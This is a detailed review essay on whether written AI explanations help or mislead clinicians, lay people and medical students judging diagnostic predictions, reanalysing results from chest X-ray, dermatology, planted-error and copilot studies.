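Written reasons could help clinicians notice that a prediction has little support, or they could make a weak prediction seem well supported. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that could detect either effect. Its 85 participants had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person read 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the prediction alone, with a heat map, with written reasons, or with both. Each prediction named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

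An image classifier made all the predictions, and 70% of them were right. A text generator trained on hospital radiology reports then wrote post-hoc explanations for the classifier's choices. These explanations were short statements about what the X-ray showed and where, unlike a modern chatbot's long arguments. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI model, so that their opinion of one kind of explanation would not affect how they treated the next.

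Participants made roughly 510 judgements of wrong predictions in each condition, far more than in the radiology experiment with GPT-4.

Three expert radiologists decided whether each predicted finding was present. They also scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was correct. An explanation can describe an image accurately and still support the wrong diagnosis. In one case, the system predicted bleeding in the lungs, which the patient did not have, and the explanation still got a high score.

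Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a more accurate and a less accurate half, which gives four combinations with right and wrong predictions.

| Prediction | Explanation | Result with written reasons alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | More accurate | Participants agreed with the prediction 10.1 points more often than with no explanation |
| Right | Less accurate | Participants were 6.6 points more accurate than with heat maps alone, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both |
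| Right | More accurate | Combined with the row below: 76.5% accuracy, 7.1 points less than with both kinds of explanation |
| Wrong | Less accurate | See the row above |

Participants were more willing to accept a prediction when it came with written reasons, which lowered their accuracy when the prediction was wrong and raised it when the prediction was right. This explains the results in the first two rows. Across all the X-rays, these effects cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions.

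Across all wrong predictions, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with written reasons than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. They agreed with 67.3% of all predictions, right or wrong, when they had written reasons, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other kinds of explanation. Since 30% of the predictions were wrong, the extra agreement with wrong predictions accounts for about 2 of these 3.5 points. The other 1.5 points come from the 70% that were right, so agreement with right predictions was only about 2 points higher. By this rough calculation, written reasons made participants more likely to agree with predictions in general and slightly worse at telling right ones from wrong ones than the other explanations did.

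The evidence comparing text with no explanation is weaker. Kayser and colleagues conclude that text leads to overreliance, but across all wrong predictions they report significant differences only between text and the other two kinds of explanation. The 10.1-point difference between text and the prediction alone applies only to wrong predictions with more accurate explanations. About 24 of the 80 X-rays had wrong predictions, and only some of those had such explanations, so this result comes from a small number of images. Some of the experiment's findings also lost statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many differences.

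The two sets of X-rays in this comparison may also have differed somewhat. The condition without explanations had nothing to score, so the researchers sorted its X-rays by the average score of the three kinds of explanation. The result is still the best available estimate of how much an accurate-sounding explanation adds to the influence of a wrong prediction, but the true figure could be much smaller than 10 points.

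### Why participants missed the flaws

In the X-ray experiment, flaws in an explanation could have been a sign that the prediction was wrong. Explanations for wrong predictions generally contained much less correct information than those for right ones. However, the same radiologists judged both the findings and the explanations, which may have strengthened this link.

The participants made little use of these flaws when the text contained them. They spent an average of 42.8 seconds on an X-ray with a written explanation and 36.0 seconds on one with the prediction alone, so they probably read the explanations. But they didn't spend longer on inaccurate explanations than on accurate ones, which they might have done if something had seemed odd.

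Participants seem to have noticed flawed heat maps more easily than flawed written reasons. Those who correctly rejected a wrong prediction rated the heat map as more useful the less accurate it was. Presumably they saw that it highlighted the wrong part of the chest and suspected an error. Ratings of written reasons showed no such pattern. However, heat maps also lowered participants' accuracy by 4.9 points when an inaccurate one accompanied a right prediction or an accurate one accompanied a wrong prediction.

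Participants did best with both a text explanation and a heat map when correct predictions came with good explanations and wrong predictions came with poor ones. In those cases, the paper reports a gain in accuracy over the prediction alone of 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another. The gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The heat map may have helped by letting readers check whether the text described the right part of the image.

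### What participants preferred

Participants' preferences did not match their performance. After the experiment, they ranked the four conditions from best to worst:

| Condition | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | 1.85 | 38.9% |
| Written reasons and heat map | 2.05 | 40.0% |
| Prediction alone | 2.98 | 14.4% |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 6.7% |

They also thought that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although the two were equally accurate. On average, they preferred written reasons to heat maps, even though they caught fewer wrong predictions with written reasons. A hospital that asked its staff to choose between the two would probably end up with written reasons, the riskier option. Providing both would have been a better choice, and was nearly as popular as written reasons alone.

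### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual references. Half of the physicians were given the original recommendations, and the other half were given a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

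The trial's public registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each answer came from.

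| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Each wrong recommendation probably did more harm than the overall loss of 14 points suggests. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those three. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the others were unaffected, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on each flawed case.

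The trial measured the harm of wrong advice together with its reasoning, because no group saw only a diagnosis.

The AI course may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, and they might have done even worse. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tests a way to make them more careful.

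### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied an AI assistant's own mistakes. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases the researchers had chosen to be difficult. In 140 consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses, brief rationales for them, and questions to ask. In the other 120, it ran in the background and the physician did not see its output.

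Running the assistant in the background shows how often physicians who can't see its suggestions make the same mistakes it does. The table gives the share of consultations in which the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's main suggestion. The figures for right suggestions are based on the assumption that the assistant's suggestion was right whenever the researchers did not count it as wrong.

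| Assistant's suggestion | Hidden from the physician | Displayed with a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Physicians matched 40% of the wrong suggestions without seeing them, so not all 29 matches in the group that saw them can be attributed to the assistant. The adjusted increase was 17.0 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). Agreement with right suggestions rose by almost the same amount, which suggests that physicians became more willing to follow the assistant in general, but no better at recognising when it was wrong.

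The published counts also allow a more worrying comparison, which Cusacovich and colleagues do not make. Physicians' first diagnosis was right in 61 consultations without the assistant and in 79 with it. Subtracting the cases in which they matched a right suggestion shows how often they were right when the assistant was wrong. This happened in 14 of 47 cases (30%) when the suggestion was hidden, but in only 6 of 51 (12%) when it was displayed. The numbers are small and come from 13 physicians, but they suggest that seeing wrong suggestions led physicians to miss some diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

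Overall, physicians still did better with the assistant, including the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, after adjustment. The benefit came from the harder cases, and in the quarter of cases that unaided physicians found easiest, accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the assistant. Some of that fall may be an artefact. The researchers used the unaided physicians' results to decide which cases were easy, so lucky answers would have made a case look easier than it was.

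One author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. As in the trial in Pakistan, no group saw the suggestions without their rationales, so the study can't show whether the rationales contributed to the overreliance.

### Can clinicians review the basis for a recommendation?

The FDA's condition that clinicians should be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation reflects a common assumption that if clinicians can see a system's reasons, they will notice bad ones and reject the recommendation. According to Vinas and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act also relies on people to oversee AI systems in high-risk areas such as healthcare and to accept or reject the systems' output.

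The assumption holds only if the explanation reveals the fault and the clinician recognises it as a fault and then changes the decision. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with deliberately biased models. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's announcement of the results, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

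The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reports that each viewed nine patient descriptions, and that 226 clinicians received predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. Their accuracy without AI was about 73%. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them.

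The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not help them regain it. The explanations were heat maps that showed where the model had gone wrong. When the model had based its prediction on age, the heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to whether a patient has pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before they can use it to find errors.

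This seems to conflict with the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, in which flawed heat maps apparently helped people reject wrong predictions. One difference may be that their participants had to rate how useful each explanation was, which the researchers asked them to do partly so that they would engage with it. Clinicians in a busy hospital wouldn't be asked to do this, so the University of Michigan result may be closer to what happens in practice.

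Written explanations might have made the bias easier to recognise, but only if they mentioned age. Few clinicians would accept "this patient probably has pneumonia because she is 84" as an argument, whereas a coloured patch over a collarbone has to be interpreted. A written explanation of the same prediction could instead describe a faint shadow in the lung, and the clinician would then have no way to discover that the prediction was based on age.

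The FDA's condition concerns what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, while these experiments measured what clinicians did. A product could therefore satisfy the condition even if clinicians accept its wrong predictions as often as they would without an explanation.

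## Does expertise protect people from a persuasive wrong explanation?

Experts are probably harder to mislead than beginners, but mostly because they are more likely to know the right answer already. There is much less evidence that they are better at recognizing a bad explanation. The main evidence comes from two experiments on skin disease, in which wrong predictions lowered lay people's accuracy but barely changed that of primary care physicians. However, the physicians had a much harder task and got only about one diagnosis in nine right on their own, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy further.

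### Two tasks with the same kinds of AI support

Xu, Hu and colleagues published the experiments in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. The detailed figures below come from the December 2025 preprint, but the published abstract gives the same numbers of participants and similar conclusions. The main results for lay people also match those that the lead author, Orson Xu, quotes in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the announcement of the published paper by his department, Columbia DBMI.

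The 623 lay people read a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier was right about ten of the 12. The 153 physicians, who had practised for six years on average, also saw 12 photographs. They had no patient history and typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph, in order of likelihood. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: eczema, Lyme disease, a lymphoma of the skin, or pityriasis rosea, a rash that usually clears up by itself. The classifier was right in about 79% of the physicians' cases.

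The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of AI support. One group saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. The other three groups each also saw one of the following: a heat map, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V. The researchers prompted GPT-4V to give short reasons for the diagnosis, list only criteria it was certain of and say nothing else. These instructions excluded doubts and evidence against the prediction, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made the explanations sound more confident.

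Some participants answered alone and then again with AI support, while others saw the AI support first and then reconsidered their answer with it hidden.

The researchers counted an explanation as high-quality if the three dermatologists' ratings averaged at least three out of five both for correctness and for how well it supported a diagnosis.

### Lay people became readier to agree

Lay people were right about 69.7% of the images on their own and 75.8% with AI support. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw the support.

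| AI support | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who became less accurate on the images the model got wrong must have accepted more wrong predictions. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations increased acceptance of right predictions by 4.8 points and of wrong ones by 6.5 points. This suggests that the explanations made people more willing to agree with the model without helping them tell which predictions were right.

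Written explanations still gave the best overall result because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people's behaviour stayed the same, the explanations would give worse results than the prediction alone once the classifier was right less than about 58% of the time.

The overall figure also combines two kinds of mistake: wrongly reassuring someone who has a melanoma, and sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor. The first is much more dangerous. AI support raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points but left accuracy on melanomas practically unchanged, so its main benefit was fewer false alarms.

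The evidence that written explanations made wrong predictions more harmful is suggestive but not conclusive. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 6.2 points more with a written explanation than without one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 1.3. A more sensitive test looks at the gap in people's accuracy between right and wrong predictions, which written explanations widened by 11.3 points compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.032). We can therefore be fairly confident that written explanations made people's accuracy depend more on the classifier's, but less sure how much of this came from extra errors when the classifier was wrong.

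The dermatologists' ratings help show which explanations persuaded people. When the prediction was right, low-quality written explanations helped lay people by about 11 points more than low-quality heat maps did. When the prediction was wrong, high-quality written explanations hurt them by 12 points more than high-quality heat maps did. The second result resembles one from the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, in which accurate details made a wrong diagnosis more convincing. But both comparisons are between kinds of explanation, so they don't show how much worse a good written explanation is than none.

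### Physicians had little accuracy to lose

By contrast, when the classifier was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points with any kind of support. In Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians catch bad explanations by comparing them with what they have learned and the diagnosis they already suspect.

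This interpretation is doubtful because the diagnosis the physicians had in mind was usually wrong. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and the right disease was among their top three in 16.1%.

Suppose 25 physicians answer alone and then see written explanations of a model's predictions. Each physician sees about 2.5 wrong predictions, which makes about 62 in all. If the physicians are as accurate on these cases as on the rest, their first answers will be right in only about seven of them. Even if the explanations led them to abandon all seven right answers, their accuracy on the wrongly predicted cases would fall by only 11.5 points. Lay people's accuracy could fall much further, because they were right about 70% of the time before they saw any advice.

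Accuracy also doesn't measure how often physicians exchange one mistake for another. For example, a physician might see a Lyme disease rash and first suspect eczema, then switch to pityriasis rosea because the classifier predicts it and GPT-4V lists reasons for it. The physician has relied too much on a wrong prediction, but accuracy doesn't change because both diagnoses are wrong. To measure this overreliance, the researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the classifier's wrong diagnosis.

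Physicians may also have resisted wrong predictions because they were cautious about all predictions, which would lead them to accept fewer wrong ones without being any better at recognising them. With AI support, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, while the classifier was right in about 79%. Even if all of those correct diagnoses matched the classifier's, physicians put its right predictions first at most about 42% of the time. Their top three diagnoses included the right disease in about 60% of all cases, so they often listed it second or third.

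The main measure would have looked much the same whether or not the physicians recognised the wrong predictions, so these results don't show that they were misled as often as lay people.

### What the medical students add

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, partly because the lay people and physicians had done such different tasks. The students relied on the classifier more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Because both groups saw the same kinds of cases, task difficulty can't explain the difference.

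The statistical test, however, uses a measure that does not separate reliance on the classifier from lack of knowledge. The researchers called participants *deferential* if they answered correctly only on cases that the classifier also got right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among people with more knowledge of skin disease.

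A physician could meet this definition without looking at the predictions. Each physician saw two or three wrongly predicted cases. A physician who ignores the classifier and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of getting both cases wrong if there are two, and a 69% chance of getting all of them wrong if there are three. Most physicians would therefore count as deferential even if the classifier had no influence on them.

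The same problem affects the comparison with students. If students were right 8% of the time on their own, they would get two out of two cases wrong 85% of the time and three out of three wrong 78% of the time. The share of students counted as deferential would then be 6 to 9 points higher than the share of physicians, even if nobody in either group used the predictions. The physicians' advantage could therefore come entirely from knowing a few more diagnoses.

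This also weakens the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. Among lay people, the deferential group was 65.8% accurate unaided, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Xu concludes in the MIT News article that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it. This may be true, but people who know less are more likely to misjudge both of the images the model got wrong, so some of the difference would appear even without AI.

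The preprint's figures don't show resilience rising steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI says it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but those with more than 20 years were not significantly different from the one-to-three-year group.

Other experiments that gave the same task to people with different levels of experience have had mixed results. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists did better than others when the prediction was wrong, but there were only five of them. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that qualified radiographers reading X-rays were more accurate than students both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, but the overall difference was not statistically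 significant. The radiographers included recent graduates, who may differ little from final-year students.

Experts may be more accurate than non-experts when the AI is wrong because they can make the diagnosis themselves, even if they are no better at judging explanations. A radiologist who can see that a scan is normal may reject a prediction of cancer without reading the reasons for it. This protects experts only when they know the answer, so it may fail in the difficult cases where advice would be most useful.

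### Did explanations help physicians less than the prediction alone?

The table shows how much physicians' accuracy improved, in percentage points, after they saw each kind of support.

| AI support | First diagnosis right | Right disease among top three |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

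Written explanations came last on both measures, but the 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and written explanations was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with explanations to 4.4 points better. The preprint gives a p-value of 0.268 in the text and 0.205 in a supplementary table, and the second fits the confidence interval. The MIT News article nevertheless says that clinicians "performed best" with only a prediction, and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* also reports this as a finding. For the top three diagnoses, heat maps had a slight lead over the prediction alone.

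If explanations really did help less, the most likely reason is that physicians followed fewer correct predictions. When the classifier was right, physicians given written explanations improved by 10 points less than those given the prediction alone, although this difference could also be due to chance. Physicians might doubt a correct prediction if the reasons given for it don't match what they see in the photograph.

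Written explanations may have helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494 with explanations and 0.084 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). But the physicians without AI didn't see the model's prediction either, so the prediction alone might have raised the correlation as much.

The p-values for the correlation suggest that the researchers used one data point per physician, with about 26 physicians in the written-explanation group. If so, the correlation shows only that physicians who scored higher overall tended to be more confident. It doesn't show that individual physicians were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. They would need that difference in confidence to know when to seek a second opinion.

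When the classifier was wrong, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than with the other kinds of support, while lay people's matched it worse. This fits the idea that experts read explanations more critically, but the evidence is weak because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions and got very few of those cases right.

### Students who had to guess

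In a separate trial, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on people with very little clinical knowledge. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* describes how they gave 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to 111 medical students in China who had finished their foundational courses but had not started their main clinical rotations. One group received no explanations, another received correct AI-generated ones, and a third received misleading ones that often used true premises to support a false conclusion.

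Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, reports these results from the trial:

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation's choice | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

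Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Teng and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, the harm from AI falsehoods is greater than the benefit from correct guidance.

The students without explanations seem to have been guessing. Licensing questions often have five options, so random guesses would be right 20% of the time, and a quarter of the wrong guesses would fall on any particular wrong option. These figures almost exactly match the first column. The trial therefore shows what happens when readers have practically no knowledge to check an explanation against. It can't show whether more knowledge would have protected them, because it had no experienced group.

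Misleading explanations strongly influenced these students, who chose the wrong option the explanation supported in about 64% of all their answers, compared with about 20% for students who saw no explanation. On questions with the most persuasive explanations, 82% chose the suggested wrong answer, compared with 42% on questions with less persuasive ones.

It is therefore puzzling that correct explanations barely helped. If students had followed them as readily as the misleading ones, they would have answered about 64% of the questions correctly, not 23%. Students who were guessing could hardly have recognised the true explanations and rejected them. Perhaps the correct explanations described the relevant medicine without pointing as clearly to one option. If so, the difference between the two groups reflects how clearly each explanation pointed to an answer, and doesn't show that false explanations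 are generally more persuasive than true ones.

The trial also had no group that saw only the suggested answers, so some students may have followed the suggestion without needing an argument.

Students were about half a point more confident when they had an explanation, whether it was correct or misleading. Those with correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Those with misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so they couldn't use their confidence to tell when they might be wrong.

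### Does it help to decide before seeing the AI's answer?

People who see a prediction before forming their own opinion may anchor on it. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, which gives them something to compare it with.

The study's evidence that people defer more when they see the AI support first is weaker than some accounts suggest. Among physicians with written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI support first. After adjustment for their characteristics and decision time, the difference was 12.1 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.150). Among lay people, the share rose by 8.4 points on average, which was also not significant after adjustment. Columbia DBMI nevertheless says that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became "noticeably more likely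 to defer to it".

Participants answered twice, and seeing the AI support before the first answer rather than after it made no detectable difference to their final accuracy. Lay people who started alone ended up 0.5 points more accurate than those who started with the support, while physicians who started alone ended up 2.0 points less accurate. Both differences could easily be chance. People who saw the support first did better on their first answer, but only because the others hadn't seen it yet.

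These averages could hide a benefit on wrong predictions, which made up only about a fifth of the cases. The preprint's abstract says that when the AI was wrong, seeing it first led to worse outcomes in both groups. The published abstract says only that seeing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which is closer to what the figures support.

The datasets analysed by Berger and colleagues suggest that answering first can also make people too reluctant to accept correct advice. This reluctance is useful for a physician whose first diagnosis is right. But the physicians in the skin experiment were usually wrong at first, so they had more to gain from changing their answers than from keeping them.

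The order might matter more when the prediction comes with an explanation. Among physicians who read written explanations, the adjusted share classed as deferential differed by 12 points between the two orders, while among those who saw only a prediction it was nearly the same in both. Reading an explanation early might make it harder to consider other diagnoses, but the contrast between the two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

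## Why can an explanation convince without informing?

An explanation can make people more willing to accept a prediction without helping them judge it. Researchers have proposed several reasons. Readers may take long or fluent text as a sign that the model is competent, or look mainly for the findings the explanation mentions, which tend to support its conclusion. They may also skip a check that seems to take more effort than it is worth. The evidence is strongest for the role of effort, because overreliance changed when experimenters made checking easier or harder. The evidence for the other two reasons is mostly indirect. One study concluded that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, but its figures suggest that the traces may have informed them a little.

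### Length, fluency and tone

In experiments with 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of how AI affects people's judgement of their own abilities, suggests that readers treat length as a sign of expertise. This habit would make sense with human authors, since someone who can write a long and detailed answer usually knows more than someone who can't, but a language model can write 200 words supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

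Experienced people may rely on surface features too. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers of two AI systems with confidence scores and short explanations, and then chose a final answer. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature predicted whether the AI's answer was right and whether the team chose it.

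A language model rated how coherent the reasoning was, and its ratings predicted which answers were right with 72% accuracy. The players' choices depended more on features such as whether the explanation contained quotations, which predicted those choices with 70% accuracy. One feature, how well the explanation used evidence from the question, was among the best predictors of both right answers and players' choices.

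These are only correlations, and the language model may have rated some reasoning as coherent because it recognised the right answer. The players rarely mentioned the explanations when they discussed what to do. When they revised an answer, they cited agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of decisions and an explanation in only 4.4%.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Critical or Compliant?*, varying the content and tone of explanations separately. Each of their 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a chain-of-thought explanation. Half the verdicts were wrong according to the benchmark that supplied the situations.

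GPT-4V wrote the original explanations. The researchers left the reasoning in some of them intact and introduced one error into each of the others by removing a necessary step, making one step contradict another, or adding an invented detail. They also gave each explanation a hesitant ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that") tone. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

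Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hesitant explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement and trust hardly changed with tone. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny.

However, these percentages seem to include the sound explanations. Participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed explanations, and in about 48% of all explanations if the sound ones are given the same weight as each kind of flaw. The three figures for tone average 46%, which is much closer to 48% than to 58%. So when the tone was confident, people may have missed more errors, raised fewer false alarms, or both. The effect was largest for missing steps, which suggests that they did miss some real errors, but part of it could be a general reluctance to criticise confident text.

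### Looking where the explanation points

A clinician who reads that a patient has typical pain, vomiting and gallstones will probably look for these findings and confirm them. This feels like a successful check, but the explanation includes them because they fit the model's prediction. Pain and vomiting would also fit a perforated ulcer, so confirming them does little to rule one out.

If people look mainly at what an explanation contains, they should find it hard to notice what is missing. Park and colleagues' results fit this prediction. The table shows how often participants said that the reasoning contained an error.

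| Explanation | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 66.3% |

Participants caught about two thirds of contradictions and invented details, but only 39% of missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the explanations the researchers collected from six models. In everyday use, people would probably catch fewer flaws of every kind, because nobody would ask them whether the reasoning contained an error.

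People who missed a flaw trusted the system almost as much as people who had read a sound explanation (3.12 and 3.23 out of 7). Those who reported a flaw rated their trust at only 1.99. This doesn't prove that noticing the flaw lowered their trust, because people who already distrusted the system may have been more likely to report one.

Knowing what to look for may help. When Park and colleagues asked an AI judge the same question they asked people, whether the reasoning contained an error, it detected 31% of missing steps. When they gave it definitions of the three kinds of error, it detected 79% without raising more false alarms. When they told it to look specifically for missing steps, it detected 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. They didn't test these instructions on people.

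The results give no sign that people who agreed with a verdict were worse at finding flaws, although Park and colleagues also argue that people examine reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. Participants mostly agreed with right verdicts, and they reported fewer errors when the verdict was right, but they also raised far fewer false alarms about sound explanations. Based on the figures in the table, d′ for missing steps was about 1.3 when the verdict was right and 0.6 when it was wrong, and it was also higher with right verdicts for the other two flaws. These estimates are rough, partly because only about four people in 100 raised a false alarm when the verdict was right.

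A simpler interpretation is that participants used the verdict as a clue to whether the reasoning was sound. This is reasonable for someone who already knows the right answer, since a wrong conclusion usually means the reasoning contains an error. But an explanation is meant to help clinicians judge whether a diagnosis is right, and clinicians who need that help can't judge the reasoning this way.

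Gor and colleagues found a related pattern among quiz players. When a team was wrong and an AI system was right, the team failed to adopt the correct answer only 3.9% of the time overall. This rose to 64.5% when one of the two AI systems agreed with the team's wrong answer. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but agreement from a second source is also a legitimate reason to keep an answer.

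None of these experiments recorded what people looked at. A more direct test would track which parts of a patient's record clinicians open after they read an explanation, and compare this with what they open after seeing only the prediction.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the benefit of catching an error, and if the effort seems too great, they accept the prediction without checking it.

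Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and a clinician needs three minutes to check a prediction and catches half of the errors. The clinician then spends an hour checking 20 predictions to catch one error. If an explanation shortens each check to 30 seconds, catching an error takes ten minutes. But if the model improves until it is wrong in 2% of cases, the clinician has to check 100 predictions to catch one error, which takes 50 minutes even with the shorter checks. A more accurate model can therefore make checking less attractive unless the checks also become easier or the remaining errors are more harmful.

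Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system:

- When the mazes were easy, people relied on wrong predictions equally often with and without explanations. As the mazes became harder, explanations began to reduce overreliance.
- Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to understand.
- People relied on wrong predictions less when they could earn more money for a correct answer.
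- People put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

These results could explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. If a question is about a short passage of text, reading the model's argument may take as much effort as reading the passage. In that case, people who would have accepted the prediction without checking will still do so.

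But effort can't be the only reason explanations convince people. If an explanation doesn't make checking easier, the theory predicts that people will accept wrong predictions as often as they would without the explanation. In the chest X-ray experiment, however, doctors and students seem to have accepted more wrong predictions when the explanations contained accurate details. Something else about the explanations, such as their fluency or the findings they mention, must account for the increase.

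### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld make the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. An explanation that describes the model's reasoning helps only if it also makes checking the answer easier than working it out from scratch.

In one of their examples, a model is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so. Finding that sentence might take several minutes, but reading it takes seconds and is enough to confirm the answer. The explanation would be useful even if the model were often wrong, because the reader could quickly see when the highlighted sentence didn't support the answer.

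The same kind of highlighting fails when the question is whether a film review is positive. In their example, the model wrongly answers that it is, and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. But the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The reader can discover this only by reading the whole review, which is the task the model was supposed to help with.

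In the pancreatitis case, a reader can check the lipase value from a single line, as with Einstein's birthplace. Checking the diagnosis is more like checking the verdict on the film, because evidence against it may be anywhere in the record.

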